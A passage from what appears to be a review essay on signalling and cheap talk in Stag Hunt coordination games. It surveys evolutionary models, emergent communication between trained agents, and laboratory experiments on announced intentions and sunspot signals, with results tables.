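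| Stag Hunt, four players (10 or 0 against 3) | 10 | 3 | More than 67% are genuine |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an imitator always earns one point more than a genuine member. Robson found that the handshake could bring cooperation in this game only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, modeled what happens next, using a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. Imitators spread and destroy cooperation until another group arrives with a different handshake, and the cycle repeats. As mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average.

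In the Stag Hunt, an established handshake is safe against a few imitators because cheating earns less than taking part. The handshake is more vulnerable at the start. Under Aumann's payoffs, it fails if there is even one imitator for every seven genuine members, and a handful of hare hunters who send the signal by accident are enough to cause this, since they play exactly like imitators. In the language models' game, the handshake can survive more imitators, who earn only the 3 points that every hare hunter earns, so selection does not help them spread.

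### Signals among neighbours

Random meetings in a huge population are a strong assumption. Zollman instead put 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid with joined edges, so each had eight neighbours. After each round, players copied a neighbour who had done better. Across 10,000 trials, more than 99.9% of players on average ended up hunting stag, and the share in any trial never fell below 98.9%.

Most of this result comes from the grid, since Skyrms had already found that players who copied successful neighbours reached stag from 99% of starting points without signals. The main figures also come from a favourable game in which stag's payoff was twice hare's, although stag hunting stayed above 96% until hare's payoff reached seven eighths of stag's. Copying matters too, because hare took over in earlier models without signals where players instead chose the best response to their neighbours'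 last moves.

Signals made it easier for a hare-hunting population to move to stag hunting. Without them, at least six players had to switch at once to start a lasting patch of stag hunters. With signals, two neighbouring players were enough, and they could switch at different times. The signal they used as a handshake only had to be rare among their neighbours, so it could work even when both signals were in use elsewhere.

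Six of the eight strategies survived side by side in the final populations, which had no single code. A player who knew where a signal came from could tell exactly which type of player had sent it, but a different type could send the same signal in another part of the grid.

### What changes when a message names an action

In all of these models the signals begin without a meaning, but *Language, Meaning and Games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) starts with players who already share a language. Some messages name an action, and saying "I will hunt stag" and then hunting hare counts as a lie. Players care first about their payoff, but when two strategies give exactly the same payoff, they prefer the more honest one.

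Demichelis and Weibull prove that in two-player coordination games with one best outcome, only that outcome is evolutionarily stable. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, this means that a population hunting hare will eventually switch to stag. The result depends on the vocabulary having a message that precisely names each action and a message that commits the sender to no action.

The argument uses the secret handshake again, but doesn't require an unused signal. Suppose players regularly use all three signals, "stag", "hare" and "I promise nothing".

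1. All three messages must pay equally well, or players would drop the worse ones. The third can never be a lie. Since players break ties in favour of honesty, nobody would use either of the others dishonestly.
2. Everyone who says "stag" therefore hunts stag, and everyone who says "hare" hunts hare, even when they meet each other. But a player who has said "stag" and heard "hare" would do better by switching to hare. This contradicts the assumption that the players were in equilibrium, so at least one message must be unused.
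3. Nobody ever hears the unused message, so it costs players nothing to change how they would respond to it. Over time their responses can drift until they no longer punish someone who sends it.
4. Newcomers can then use the message as a handshake, hunt stag with each other and spread.

The first two steps depend on messages that name actions. If no message named an action, no one could lie, and the preference for honesty would have no effect. The game would then be ordinary cheap talk. A general cooperative word such as "together" would count as an action name only if the players agreed that saying it and then hunting hare was dishonest.

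The theorem selects the good outcome, but the words need not keep their ordinary meanings. Demichelis and Weibull give an example in which both players say "hare" and then hunt stag, because each would hunt hare on hearing anything else. A player who honestly said "stag" would make the other hunt hare, so both keep lying.

Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, objects that the result depends on players preferring honesty only to break ties between equal payoffs. If lying instead slightly lowers a player's payoff, and other gains can make up for the loss, bad outcomes can be stable again. In Heller's example, two players choose among actions A, B and C. Their payoffs are 3, 2 and 1 respectively if they choose the same action, and 0 if they don't. They use four messages about equally often, and both play C if their messages match and B otherwise. Their average payoff is 1¾, when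 it could be 3.

This arrangement is stable because any message that becomes more popular produces more matches, which yield only 1, so players have a reason to use the others more. All four messages therefore stay in use, and none is free to serve as a handshake. A small penalty for lying changes only how often each message is used. About a quarter of the players, or slightly fewer, still say "I will play A" although nobody ever plays it.

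Heller also shows that the result doesn't depend on a preference for honesty. If one of two messages were slightly harder to pronounce and players used this as a tie-breaker, they couldn't use both in equilibrium, and only the efficient outcome would be stable. This weakens the idea that the messages' ordinary meaning produces the efficient outcome. In the proof, the action names and the preference for honesty serve to keep some message unused, which other things could also do.

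In the Stag Hunt, there is even less reason to think that messages must name actions. Heller summarises earlier results showing that with only two actions and many possible messages, only nearly efficient outcomes are stable, even when lying carries no penalty. The number of messages matters. With two signals, for example, the Individualists needlessly hunt hare in half their meetings, but with ten equally common signals they would do so in only a tenth.

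These results describe what lasts in a population over a very long time. The language models in the four-player experiment played a few rounds and did not train between them. An arbitrary signal can lead a population to choose stag after many generations of trial and error, but a player who sees the signal for the first time has no such history.

### Agents that learn to talk by training

Since the 2010s, researchers have used neural networks in place of urns and populations. The networks try out actions and messages, and reinforcement learning makes those that led to higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the resulting codes emergent communication.

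*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, an early study by Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), had two agents divide a set of items, to which each assigned its own private values. The agents could make proposals, which took effect if the other accepted, and could exchange non-binding strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning. Agents that each maximised their own reward learned to negotiate with proposals but did not learn to use the symbols effectively. Agents that shared the total reward learned to use the symbols and divided the items better as a result.

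Selfish agents can learn cheap talk. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) later trained selfish agents that communicated in partly competitive games, and the agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Agents also learned to communicate in a slightly modified version of the negotiation game, where dividing items involves a conflict of interest that the Stag Hunt lacks. Communication there depended on both agents gaining from it.

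Researchers also have to establish that the agents are communicating at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. They trained agents on small games with random payoffs and found messages that predicted the sender's next action but did not affect what the other agent did. The same network produced the sender's message and its action, so the two could be related even if the message served no purpose.

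Their remedy was to change the message while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the receiver's choice changed. If an agent hunts stag 80% of the time after red and 20% of the time after green, the signal affects its choice, but if it hunts stag 80% of the time after either, the signal has no effect, however well it predicts the sender's behaviour. High cooperation doesn't show that receivers use the messages either, since the agents might have reached stag without them.

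### Partners and strangers

Agents often train in self-play, meaning with copies of themselves or with one fixed partner, and can develop a code that works very well between them but that nobody else understands. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth.

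Two agents trained together can learn to pull the fourth lever every time and earn 1 point, while another pair might settle on the seventh. If each training run is equally likely to end on any of the nine 1-point levers, agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. If they both chose the odd lever, they would earn 0.9 points, about eight times as much, although a pair that learned this choice would score slightly lower in training.

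Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, recreates this problem by randomly relabeling equivalent options, so that one agent's fourth lever may be its partner's seventh. Agents can't benefit from an arbitrary choice, so they learn to pull the one lever that differs from the rest. The method also improved play between separately trained agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give limited hints.

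The same reasoning applies to Lewis's signals. Red and green are interchangeable, and randomly relabelling them would make either convention useless. Two separately trained pairs would share a convention only half the time. A word like "stag" lets strangers tell the options apart if both already know what it names, but to an agent trained from scratch on bare symbols, the word is as arbitrary as red or green.

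More recent experiments show that partners can coordinate without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver in a Lewis game with two states and two actions. The sender never saw what the receiver did, and neither knew in advance which action suited which state. They learned only from the reward. In 1,000 runs, pairs of agents learned to coordinate almost perfectly. Yet in about 40% of the runs, if the sender had received its own signal, it would have taken the opposite action to the receiver.

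This is possible because each pair needs two codes, one for each direction. Red may mean state 1 when Alice speaks to Bob and state 2 when Bob speaks to Alice. Each agent then speaks one code and understands another, and the mismatch doesn't show up in the rewards.

A newcomer reveals it quickly. Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent after 10,000 rounds and gave the group another 10,000 to adjust. The average reward fell from the maximum to 80% of it. Pairs that shared one code adapted well, but those with opposite codes generally didn't, since the newcomer heard red used in two contradictory ways. (The agents' built-in experimentation had ended by then, which may have made the old habits harder to break.)

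Starting with three agents that all played with each other prevented nearly all of this. Senders and receivers then agreed about the signals 98% of the time, and adding a fourth agent caused no lasting trouble. The third agent helps because it has to interpret signals from both of the others with one set of rules, which forces them to use the signals in the same way. Three agents weren't enough when two of them never played together. Those groups reached only 71% of the maximum reward once that pair could play each other.

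An established code can still change if speakers and listeners change together. Chrupała modelled how honeybees may have moved from dancing on horizontal combs to dancing on vertical ones. On a horizontal comb a bee can dance straight towards the food, but on a vertical one it has to translate the direction into an angle from the vertical. A bee that changes how it dances will mislead nestmates that still read the dance the old way. When vertical combs brought a large enough benefit and mutations were large enough, the simulated colonies reliably moved from one code to the other without communication breaking down. When mutations were small, the outcome also depended on how closely changes in dancing were tied to changes in reading the dance.

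## Experiments in which people announce an intended action

People in a laboratory already share a language, so they don't have to build up a code as the simulated agents did. They only have to decide what to say and whether to believe what they hear. In a typical experiment, a dozen or more people play the same small game ten or more times for money. Experimenters usually pair them anonymously and change the pairs after every round, as Crawford explains, so that nobody has a reputation to protect. Before choosing an action, one or both players send a message from a fixed menu, such as "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B".

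The actions usually have neutral names such as A and B or 1 and 2. "Stag" and "hare" stand for them here.

### One speaker or two

*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compared ways of letting people talk before a game in which each player prefers a different meeting place. Without messages, according to Crawford, the players met 41% of the time. When one of them could announce a plan, they met 95% of the time, almost always at the speaker's favourite place. When both announced a plan at the same time, they met only 55% of the time, and three rounds of announcements raised this to 63%.

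As in the models, a second speaker can undo the agreement by contradicting the first.

In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), the same team found a different pattern in the Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters earned 1,000 points each, a hare hunter always earned 800, and a player who hunted stag alone earned nothing. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0% of pairs when neither could send a message, 53% when one could and 90% when both could.

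With these payoffs, hunting stag makes sense only for a player who is at least 80% sure the other will too. A message from one player helps less here because it reassures only the listener, and the speaker still has to guess whether the listener believed it. When both players say "stag", both get some reassurance. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports that in the first 11 rounds listeners who heard "stag" hunted stag 82% of the time, so a speaker who then hunted stag could expect 820 points, barely more than the certain 800 from hare. With one speaker, the share of pairs in which both hunted stag fell from 65% in those rounds to 53% in the rest.

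### Testing Aumann's objection

These payoffs don't fully test Aumann's objection that a hare hunter would say "stag" too, because a hare hunter gains nothing by lying in this game. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore ran the 1992 game in Manchester alongside a second version, in which a hare hunter got 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if the other player hunted hare. In each of ten rounds, players faced a new opponent and both announced a plan.

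Without messages, people played the two versions similarly, with both players hunting stag in 2% of pairs in the first and 5.5% in the second. With messages, they also said "stag" at similar rates, 86% of the time in the first version and 81% in the second. But they followed through far more often in the first version. There, both players said "stag" on 148 occasions and both then hunted it on 137 of them, compared with 32 of 130 in the second version, which is about what would happen if each player had ignored the messages and tossed a coin.

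Messages raised the share of pairs playing efficiently to 70% in the first version but only to 18.5% in the second. In the second version, messages led more people to hunt stag, but they also raised mismatches from 27% of pairs to 47%, and the stag hunter in each mismatched pair earned nothing. The published rates imply that the average payoff rose from about 684 points to 886 in the first version but fell slightly in the second, from about 649 to 638.

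Clark and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded honesty. A hare hunter got 900 points if the other player also hunted hare and only 700 otherwise, so a player who planned to hunt hare had no reason to announce "stag". People kept 18 of 25 agreements to hunt stag and 21 of 22 to hunt hare. But only about half of all announcements were "stag", and most pairs ended up hunting hare. Two hare hunters each got 900 of a possible 1,000 points, so players had little to gain by proposing stag. Given how the others behaved, announcing "hare" was the better choice, and would have remained so unless two hare hunters had got less than about 850 each. Believable messages therefore don't guarantee the best outcome, because people can use them to agree on the safe one.

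Charness tested Aumann's objection in Barcelona and got nearly the opposite result to the second Manchester version. One player in each pair marked a plan on a slip of paper, the experimenters passed it to the other player, and both then chose stag or hare. Two stag hunters got 90 each, two hare hunters got 70 each, and a hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got 80. A lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. For stag to be worth choosing, a player had to be 67% confident that the partner would hunt stag when that payoff was 50, and 87.5% confident when it was 0.

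Speakers said "stag" 95% of the time, and both players hunted stag in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% without messages. The rates hardly differed between the three versions, so the extra risk did not deter people.

To check whether people had simply felt bound by a promise in their own handwriting, Charness had another group play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips of paper. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but cooperated in only seven of those 71, so writing a promise down was not enough to make people keep it when breaking it paid more.

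### Why the two tests disagree

Charness ran the second Manchester version in Barcelona with one speaker, and all 120 messages said "stag". Both players then hunted stag in 84% of pairs, compared with 18.5% in Manchester, so the payoffs don't explain the low Manchester rate. In Manchester, both players spoke, they typed their messages into a computer, and they were different people from the Barcelona players and may have had different expectations of one another. Charness mentions all three differences but doesn't choose between them as explanations.

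Adding a second speaker may make the announcements less reliable. A lone speaker who says "stag" and expects the listener to believe it has no new reason to switch, because they hear nothing before choosing. When both players speak, undecided players can also say "stag", so the word is weaker evidence of a settled plan.

*Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024), a later experiment with Americans recruited online, supports the same conclusion. Players got $9 each if both hunted stag and $7 each if both hunted hare, as in Aumann's example but in dollars instead of points. In the last five of 15 rounds, both players hunted stag in 20% of pairs without messages, 90% with messages from one player, and 51% with messages from both.

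But the pairs with two speakers failed whenever they didn't both say "stag", whereas most pairs in Manchester agreed on stag and then didn't hunt it. Only 62% of the two-speaker pairs both said "stag", compared with 92% of lone speakers. The second message gave each pair another chance to hear "hare". Each of Agranov's conditions also had only about 20 people, who kept meeting one another, so a few bad early rounds could have changed how a whole group played.

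The advantage of two speakers in the Stag Hunt is therefore less certain than the 1992 figures suggest. It appeared when hare hunters had nothing to gain by lying, which is also true of the four-player game that the language models played. When hare hunters could gain by lying, one speaker did better than two in the only one of these experiments that tested both.

### Choosing first and speaking afterwards

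Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if players choose an action and then a message, but much less clear if they send the message first. Charness tested this by having speakers record their decision before they wrote their message, and all the players knew about this order.

Of six groups of six people, two hunted stag nearly all the time, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Overall, both players hunted stag in 38% of pairs, well below the 86% when speakers wrote the message first. The 38% rate was not significantly different from the rate without messages under the most conservative statistical test, although less conservative tests showed a small improvement.

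The messages help to explain this. Speakers who had chosen stag said so 84 times out of 85, but those who had chosen hare also said "stag" 63 times out of 95. Hearing "stag" therefore raised the probability that the speaker had chosen it only from about 47% to 57%, and a listener needed to be more than 80% sure of that before joining in.

When speakers sent their message before choosing, 94% of those who said "stag" went on to hunt it. This suggests that speaking affected the speakers' own choices. A self-committing message gives its speaker a reason to follow through, but a speaker who has already chosen hare can no longer act on that reason. The language models in the four-player game also spoke before they chose.

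### When only one player gains

In all the Stag Hunts described so far, both players gain equally by moving from hare to stag. Agranov also ran a version in which two stag hunters earned the same total as before, but only one of them did better than if both had hunted hare. Both players hunted stag in 2% of pairs without messages, 27% with one speaker and 28% with two.

People still mostly did what the message proposed. With one speaker, both players followed the message in at least 80% of cases. But speakers proposed stag much less often. Those with nothing to gain proposed it 48% of the time and, oddly, those who stood to gain proposed it only 38% of the time.

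Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that found something similar when the message came from outside the game. The experimenters publicly suggested an outcome, which players were free to ignore. When three outcomes were equally good for everyone, naming one of them raised coordination from 40% to 98%. But naming an action clearly is not enough if people dislike the outcome. Suggestions of inefficient outcomes worked only 17% to 25% of the time, and suggestions of unfair ones 16%.

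The table gives the share of pairs in which both players hunted stag. The 1992 figures cover the second half of the experiment, Agranov's cover the last third, and the others cover every round.

| Experiment and payoffs | No messages | One speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Communication in coordination games*: hare hunter gains nothing by lying | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues: same payoffs | 2% | – | 70% |
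| Charness: same payoffs | – | 72% | – |
| Clark and colleagues: hare hunter gains by lying | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness: the same Manchester payoffs | – | 84% | – |
| Charness: own payoffs, hare hunter gains by lying | 16% | 86% | – |
| Agranov: equal gains from stag | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov: only one player gains from stag | 2% | 27% | 28% |

### Groups that one holdout can ruin

A rough calculation from the first Manchester version suggests that larger groups could coordinate less often than pairs. People there said "stag" 85.5% of the time, and when both players had said it, 96.3% of choices were stag. If everyone spoke and acted independently at those rates, and a group succeeded only when all its members said and chose stag, pairs would succeed 68% of the time, close to the actual 70%. Groups of four would succeed 46% of the time and groups of nine only 17%, mainly because somebody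 would be more likely to say "hare".

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and in what they call the Minimum game the payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own effort).

If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1, so one holdout was enough to reduce the earnings of everyone who chose 7, as in the four-player Stag Hunt. If the other eight would each choose either 7 or 1, then 7 was the better choice only for a player who was at least about 92% sure that each of them would choose 7, compared with 67% in the four-player Stag Hunt.

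Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7, and the screen showed how many people had sent each number. After the round, players learned the lowest effort chosen, but not who or how many had chosen it. Blume and Ortmann compared these groups with others that couldn't send messages. They made the same comparison in a Median game, in which payoffs depended on the group's middle choice and a single holdout could do little to lower the others' payoffs.

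Messages helped people coordinate on the efficient outcome in these games, and people's actions often matched the numbers they had sent. But group members did not all send the same message, and the messages changed from round to round, which Blume and Ortmann think may reflect attempts to negotiate. The groups had time to negotiate because the same nine people stayed together, whereas most people in the experiments with pairs faced a new partner every round.

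The number of speakers may also matter more in a large group. Charness mentions work by Weber and colleagues on a similar game, in which groups coordinated more when a larger share of their members spoke at once.

### Words compared with past behaviour

People can also judge a partner by what that person did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students in Pittsburgh play a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced a plan. In others, one player saw what the partner had done in the previous round against somebody else. In a third set of sessions, players got neither kind of information.

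In the Stag Hunt experiment, two stag hunters got 70 points each, a hare hunter got 55 whatever the other player did, and a lone stag hunter got 10. The published rates imply that both players hunted stag in about 36% of pairs with no information, 59% when one player could see the other's last move, and 75% when one could announce an intended move. After a "stag" announcement, listeners hunted stag 98% of the time and speakers 92%. Each condition had only three sessions, and the difference between announcing a move and seeing the last one was not statistically significant.

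A past action is harder to fake than a message about the coming round, but someone who hunted hare last time may have since decided to hunt stag. Players who saw that their partner had last hunted hare still hunted stag 56% of the time, whereas those whose partner announced "hare" did so only 13% of the time.

In the other two games, where speakers have more reason to mislead, what players said predicted their behaviour less well than their past actions did. The table shows how often each signal matched what the player did next.

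| Game | Announced plan | Previous action |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% |

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, speakers in Pittsburgh kept about half of their promises to cooperate, compared with a tenth in Barcelona. Cheating a cooperator gained a player 10 points in Pittsburgh and 30 in Barcelona, which may explain some of the difference. Many people seem willing to give up a small gain to keep their word.

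### How much people need to say

In the experiments with pairs, a player's message announced one of two plans, which conveys no more than a choice between the words "stag" and "hare". When both players could send a message and hare hunters had nothing to gain by lying, these messages brought 70% to 90% of pairs to stag. A one-word message can therefore be enough for people to coordinate, at least in pairs and when it plainly names an action.

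A fixed menu also makes clear to everyone which action each message refers to and that it describes the speaker's own plan, which can be unclear when speakers choose their own words. Like Ellingsen and Östling, Clark and colleagues suspect that a request would help less than a statement of intent, but they did not test this.

Free conversation could help more where the menus of messages worked badly, because people could also ask for a promise or answer a doubt. Agranov suggests testing whether free-form messages reduce the harm from unequal payoffs. Charness cites experiments in which bargaining went better when communication was more personal, perhaps because breaking one's word then feels like a more serious violation of a social norm.

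The case for conversation is clearest when people know different things. Crawford describes an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which buyers and sellers each knew only their own valuation of an item. When they communicated face to face or in writing, they often revealed enough to reach better deals than theory allows for purely self-interested traders. In an ordinary Stag Hunt, everyone knows the payoffs, so players have less to explain to each other.

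In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), 127 pairs of students played 40 rounds of an online Stag Hunt without being told the payoffs, which they had to work out as they played. Both players came to hunt stag more often over time, but only in the pairs that could communicate. Talking could have helped them share what they had learned about the payoffs as well as announce their plans, and the comparison with pairs that couldn't talk doesn't separate these two effects. The language models had the payoffs in their prompts, so the fixed-menu experiments are closer to their situation.

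## Experiments in which people get signals with no fixed meaning

With fixed menus, people didn't have to decide what a message meant. When a signal doesn't name an action, they need some other reason to read it the same way. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) uses an example from Lewis, in which the sexton of a Boston church signalled to Paul Revere in 1775 with lanterns in the belfry: none if the British soldiers were staying put, one if they were coming by land, and two if by sea. Nothing about two lanterns suggests the sea, so the code worked because the two men had agreed on it beforehand.

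Lewis thought that players could do without an agreement if one meaning stood out, as Grand Central did for Schelling's students, or if they remembered what a signal led to last time. Blume and colleagues find it implausible that players with no agreement, obvious meaning or precedent would coordinate straight away, though they might learn to. If two players each pick a one-to-one code at random, the chance that they pick the same one falls from one in two with two signals to one in six with three and one in 24 with four.

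### Learning a meaning in the laboratory

In 1998 Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle tested whether people could learn a shared code using signals with no fixed meaning, in games where a sender knows a fact and a receiver has to act on it. Small populations of players developed shared meanings for the signals fairly quickly.

A code is harder to sustain when the sender sometimes gains by misleading the receiver. The 2017 survey gives an example with three equally likely states, each with one act that suits the receiver best. The sender always gets 8 points for being honest, but would get 9 in state 2 if the receiver believed it was state 1, or in state 3 if the receiver believed it was state 2. A code with a separate signal for each state can't last, because a sender in state 2 would use the signal for state 1. A code with one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3 can last, because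 the sender gets nothing for passing off state 3 as state 1 and so has no reason to cheat.

*Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1997) reports experiments under several sets of incentives, some with meaningless messages and some with messages that already had a meaning. When people managed to communicate, their interests usually overlapped at least in part. In some cases where the messages already had a meaning, people stuck to the obvious one, and some kept being taken advantage of.

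### A coin toss that everyone can see

Players in the Stag Hunt have no hidden facts to report, so they need only a reason to expect the same action from one another. A random event that they all observe can provide one. Economists call such an event a sunspot. It doesn't affect the payoffs, and it matters only if people expect others to respond to it.

If a light turns red or green at random before each round of the four-player Stag Hunt, everyone can hunt stag on red and hare on green. No player gains by being the only one to break this rule, because all hunting stag and all hunting hare are both equilibria. Players average 6.5 points, which is more than they would get by always hunting hare and less than by always hunting stag. The opposite rule, with stag on green, is just as stable, and so is ignoring the light.

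Aumann described this kind of arrangement, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. It is more useful in the Battle of the Sexes, where a coin toss can fairly decide which player's favourite event they both attend. Farrell and Rabin's "odd or even" rule does the same without an outside coin.

In theory, the coin's labels don't matter as long as everyone reads them the same way, just as the words "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" didn't matter in Farrell and Rabin's example of a job applicant.

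### Action names and symbols in the same game

Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested whether a signal has to name the action. They kept the game fixed and changed only the labels, which makes the test unusually direct.

In one experiment, 214 students in Hong Kong played 60 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with actions called X and Y. If both players chose X, one got 9 points and the other got 3. If both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed, and if they chose differently, both got nothing. Players who randomized between X and Y at the equilibrium probabilities would choose the same action 37.5% of the time and average 2.25 points a round.

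Before each round, some students saw a computer announce X or Y with equal probability. Others saw it announce @ or #, and a third group saw no announcement. Both members of a pair saw the same announcement and knew this. Pairs who followed it would average 6 points per player. The instructions never called the announcements recommendations and let the players decide whether to take notice of them.

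Some students played in groups of six and met a randomly chosen partner from their group each round. The rest kept one partner throughout. The table shows how often the two players chose the same action.

| | X or Y announced | @ or # announced | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, all 60 rounds | 91% | 58% | 55% |
| Changing partners, last 10 rounds | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| Same partner, all 60 rounds | 86% | 91% | 87% |
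| Same partner, last 10 rounds | 88% | 100% | 80% |

When partners changed, the names made a large difference, but the 3-point gap between symbols and silence could easily have been due to chance.

All nine groups that saw X or Y took the announcement literally, although playing Y on "X" and X on "Y" would have worked equally well. One group followed the announcements for 60 rounds without a failure. The slowest group met 73% of the time overall, but every time in the last ten rounds.

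Duffy and colleagues credit five of the nine groups that saw symbols with a convention, which they identified from the most common outcomes in the last ten rounds. Three groups took @ to mean X, and two took it to mean Y. One of those two is doubtful, because over the whole session its members met at Y about 42% of the time after either symbol. The other four groups had no convention at the end. One of them played much as the theory of mixed actions predicts, and in another most pairs met at Y whatever the computer announced. Only one of the nine groups met every time in the last ten rounds.

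Even a group with a convention could keep failing to coordinate. In one such group, pairs met at X in 81% of rounds after @ but at Y in only 32% of rounds after #. In most of the other rounds after #, each player chose their own favourite. The choices alone don't show whether the players who preferred X failed to understand what # meant to the others or understood it and declined to give way.

### What a regular partner changes

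When people kept the same partner throughout, the differences between names, symbols and silence were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people learned symbols as easily as names, because most could coordinate by remembering the last round and taking turns. Seven of the nine pairs without announcements took turns, usually by switching every round, though in one pair each player got their favourite outcome for about 30 rounds in a row.

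Two of the eight pairs who saw symbols also took turns and ignored the computer. The other six formed a convention, and in five of them @ meant X. Two of these pairs met in all 60 rounds, so they must have read the symbols the same way from the start, by luck or because one reading stood out. Duffy and colleagues point out that X comes before Y in the alphabet and that @ sits to the left of # on a keyboard. The instructions also listed @ first, so the order may have hinted at matching @ with X even though the symbols had no meaning of their own.

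It is also easier to agree with a regular partner than with a group. In the groups of six, a player who had worked out what a signal meant with one partner might, in the next round, meet someone who took it to mean the opposite. Players saw only what happened in their own pair, so they learned about the rest of the group one partner at a time.

### When people follow a random announcement

In a market experiment, Duffy and Fisher (2005) reported what they call the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*. They concluded that for these equilibria to occur, people must share an understanding of what the announcement means. According to Duffy and colleagues, people in such experiments ignore an announcement when neither precedent nor an obvious reading links it to an action.

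Whether people coordinated on the announcements also depended on the market's rules. They always did in a call market, where traders submit their orders without seeing anyone else's, but only occasionally in a double auction, where they could watch the bids and offers. This resembles the result for regular partners in Hong Kong. People who can see what others are doing have less use for an outside signal.

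Whether people follow a signal also depends on which action they would choose without it. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2011) used a game with several equilibria. One was risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it was the best bet for players unsure what the others would do. In the first section's two-player Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both players to choose Hare. The experiment varied how many signals people received and how likely they were to receive the same ones.

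When everyone saw the same conspicuous signal, people readily came to follow it. Private signals that usually matched could also sway them, even where following such signals was not an equilibrium. But adding private signals weakened the effect of the public one. Fehr and colleagues found that signals drew people away from the risk-dominant choice more strongly when the signals were more closely correlated and easier to combine. These results favour a public signal over separate private ones, provided the players don't also receive private signals that suggest a different action.

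In a Stag Hunt, following a random signal is wasteful because it sends everyone after hare part of the time. There is some evidence that people notice this. Duffy and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people followed recommendations much less often when another equilibrium would have paid more. However, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) found in *Are Sunspots Learnable?* that people coordinated on random announcements in a simulated economy where firms became more productive as others employed more workers. The economy had high and low stable states, and everyone earned more in the high one. Some groups instead appeared to settle in either the high or the low state.

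### Messages about the speaker's attitude to risk

A message can have a clear meaning without naming an action. In *Coordination and Cheap Talk*, Buyukboyaci and Kucuksenel (2016) tested such messages in a Stag Hunt with 144 students in Ankara. Two stag hunters got 770 tokens each, a lone stag hunter got 70, and a hare hunter always got 570. Stag was therefore the better choice only for a player at least 71% sure that the partner would also choose stag.

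The students first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, which sorted them into three groups by their taste for risk. They then played 12 rounds of the Stag Hunt with changing partners. In one condition, one player in each pair could announce an action. In another, that player could claim to belong to one of the three risk groups. In both, the speaker could lie or stay silent. A third condition had no messages.

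| | Action announced | Risk group announced | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag | 67% | 9% | 11% |
| Individual stag choices, rounds 1–4 | 69% | 38% | 36% |
| Individual stag choices, rounds 9–12 | 78% | 19% | 23% |

The 67% falls between the 53% and 72% from the two earlier experiments in which one player sent messages and a player hunting hare gained nothing by lying. Claims about risk had no effect, and the players who received them drifted towards hare just as people did without messages.

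Listeners had little reason to respond to the speakers' claims. Speakers who claimed to belong to the most risk-loving group hunted stag 34% of the time, so a listener who also hunted stag could expect only 308 tokens, compared with a guaranteed 570 from hunting hare. Speakers who claimed to belong to the most cautious group hunted stag almost as often, 31% of the time.

The players could have turned "I belong to Group 1" into a code for stag, since anyone could send it for free. A speaker who used it that way would also have had good reason to choose stag if the listener understood. But speakers sent that message in only 20% of their turns, and the code did not become established over 12 rounds with changing partners. Many speakers told the truth about their group, so the message kept its literal meaning. *Costly Pre‐Play Communication and Coordination in Stag‐Hunt Games* (Buyukboyaci and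 Küçükşenel, 2017) reports a later experiment that found the same contrast when messages cost money. Announcing an action increased stag hunting, but making a claim about risk did not.

Silence had no agreed meaning either. When a speaker could have announced an action but sent nothing, listeners hunted stag only 15% of the time, apparently because they took silence to mean the speaker would hunt hare. The silent speakers themselves hunted stag 38% of the time, although this happened in only 23 pairings.

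This experiment is a weaker test of action names than the one in Hong Kong because the messages differed in subject as well as wording. Announcing an action tells the listener about a plan, while announcing a risk group tells them about earlier choices, and they have to guess what those imply for the game.

### How far the comparison goes

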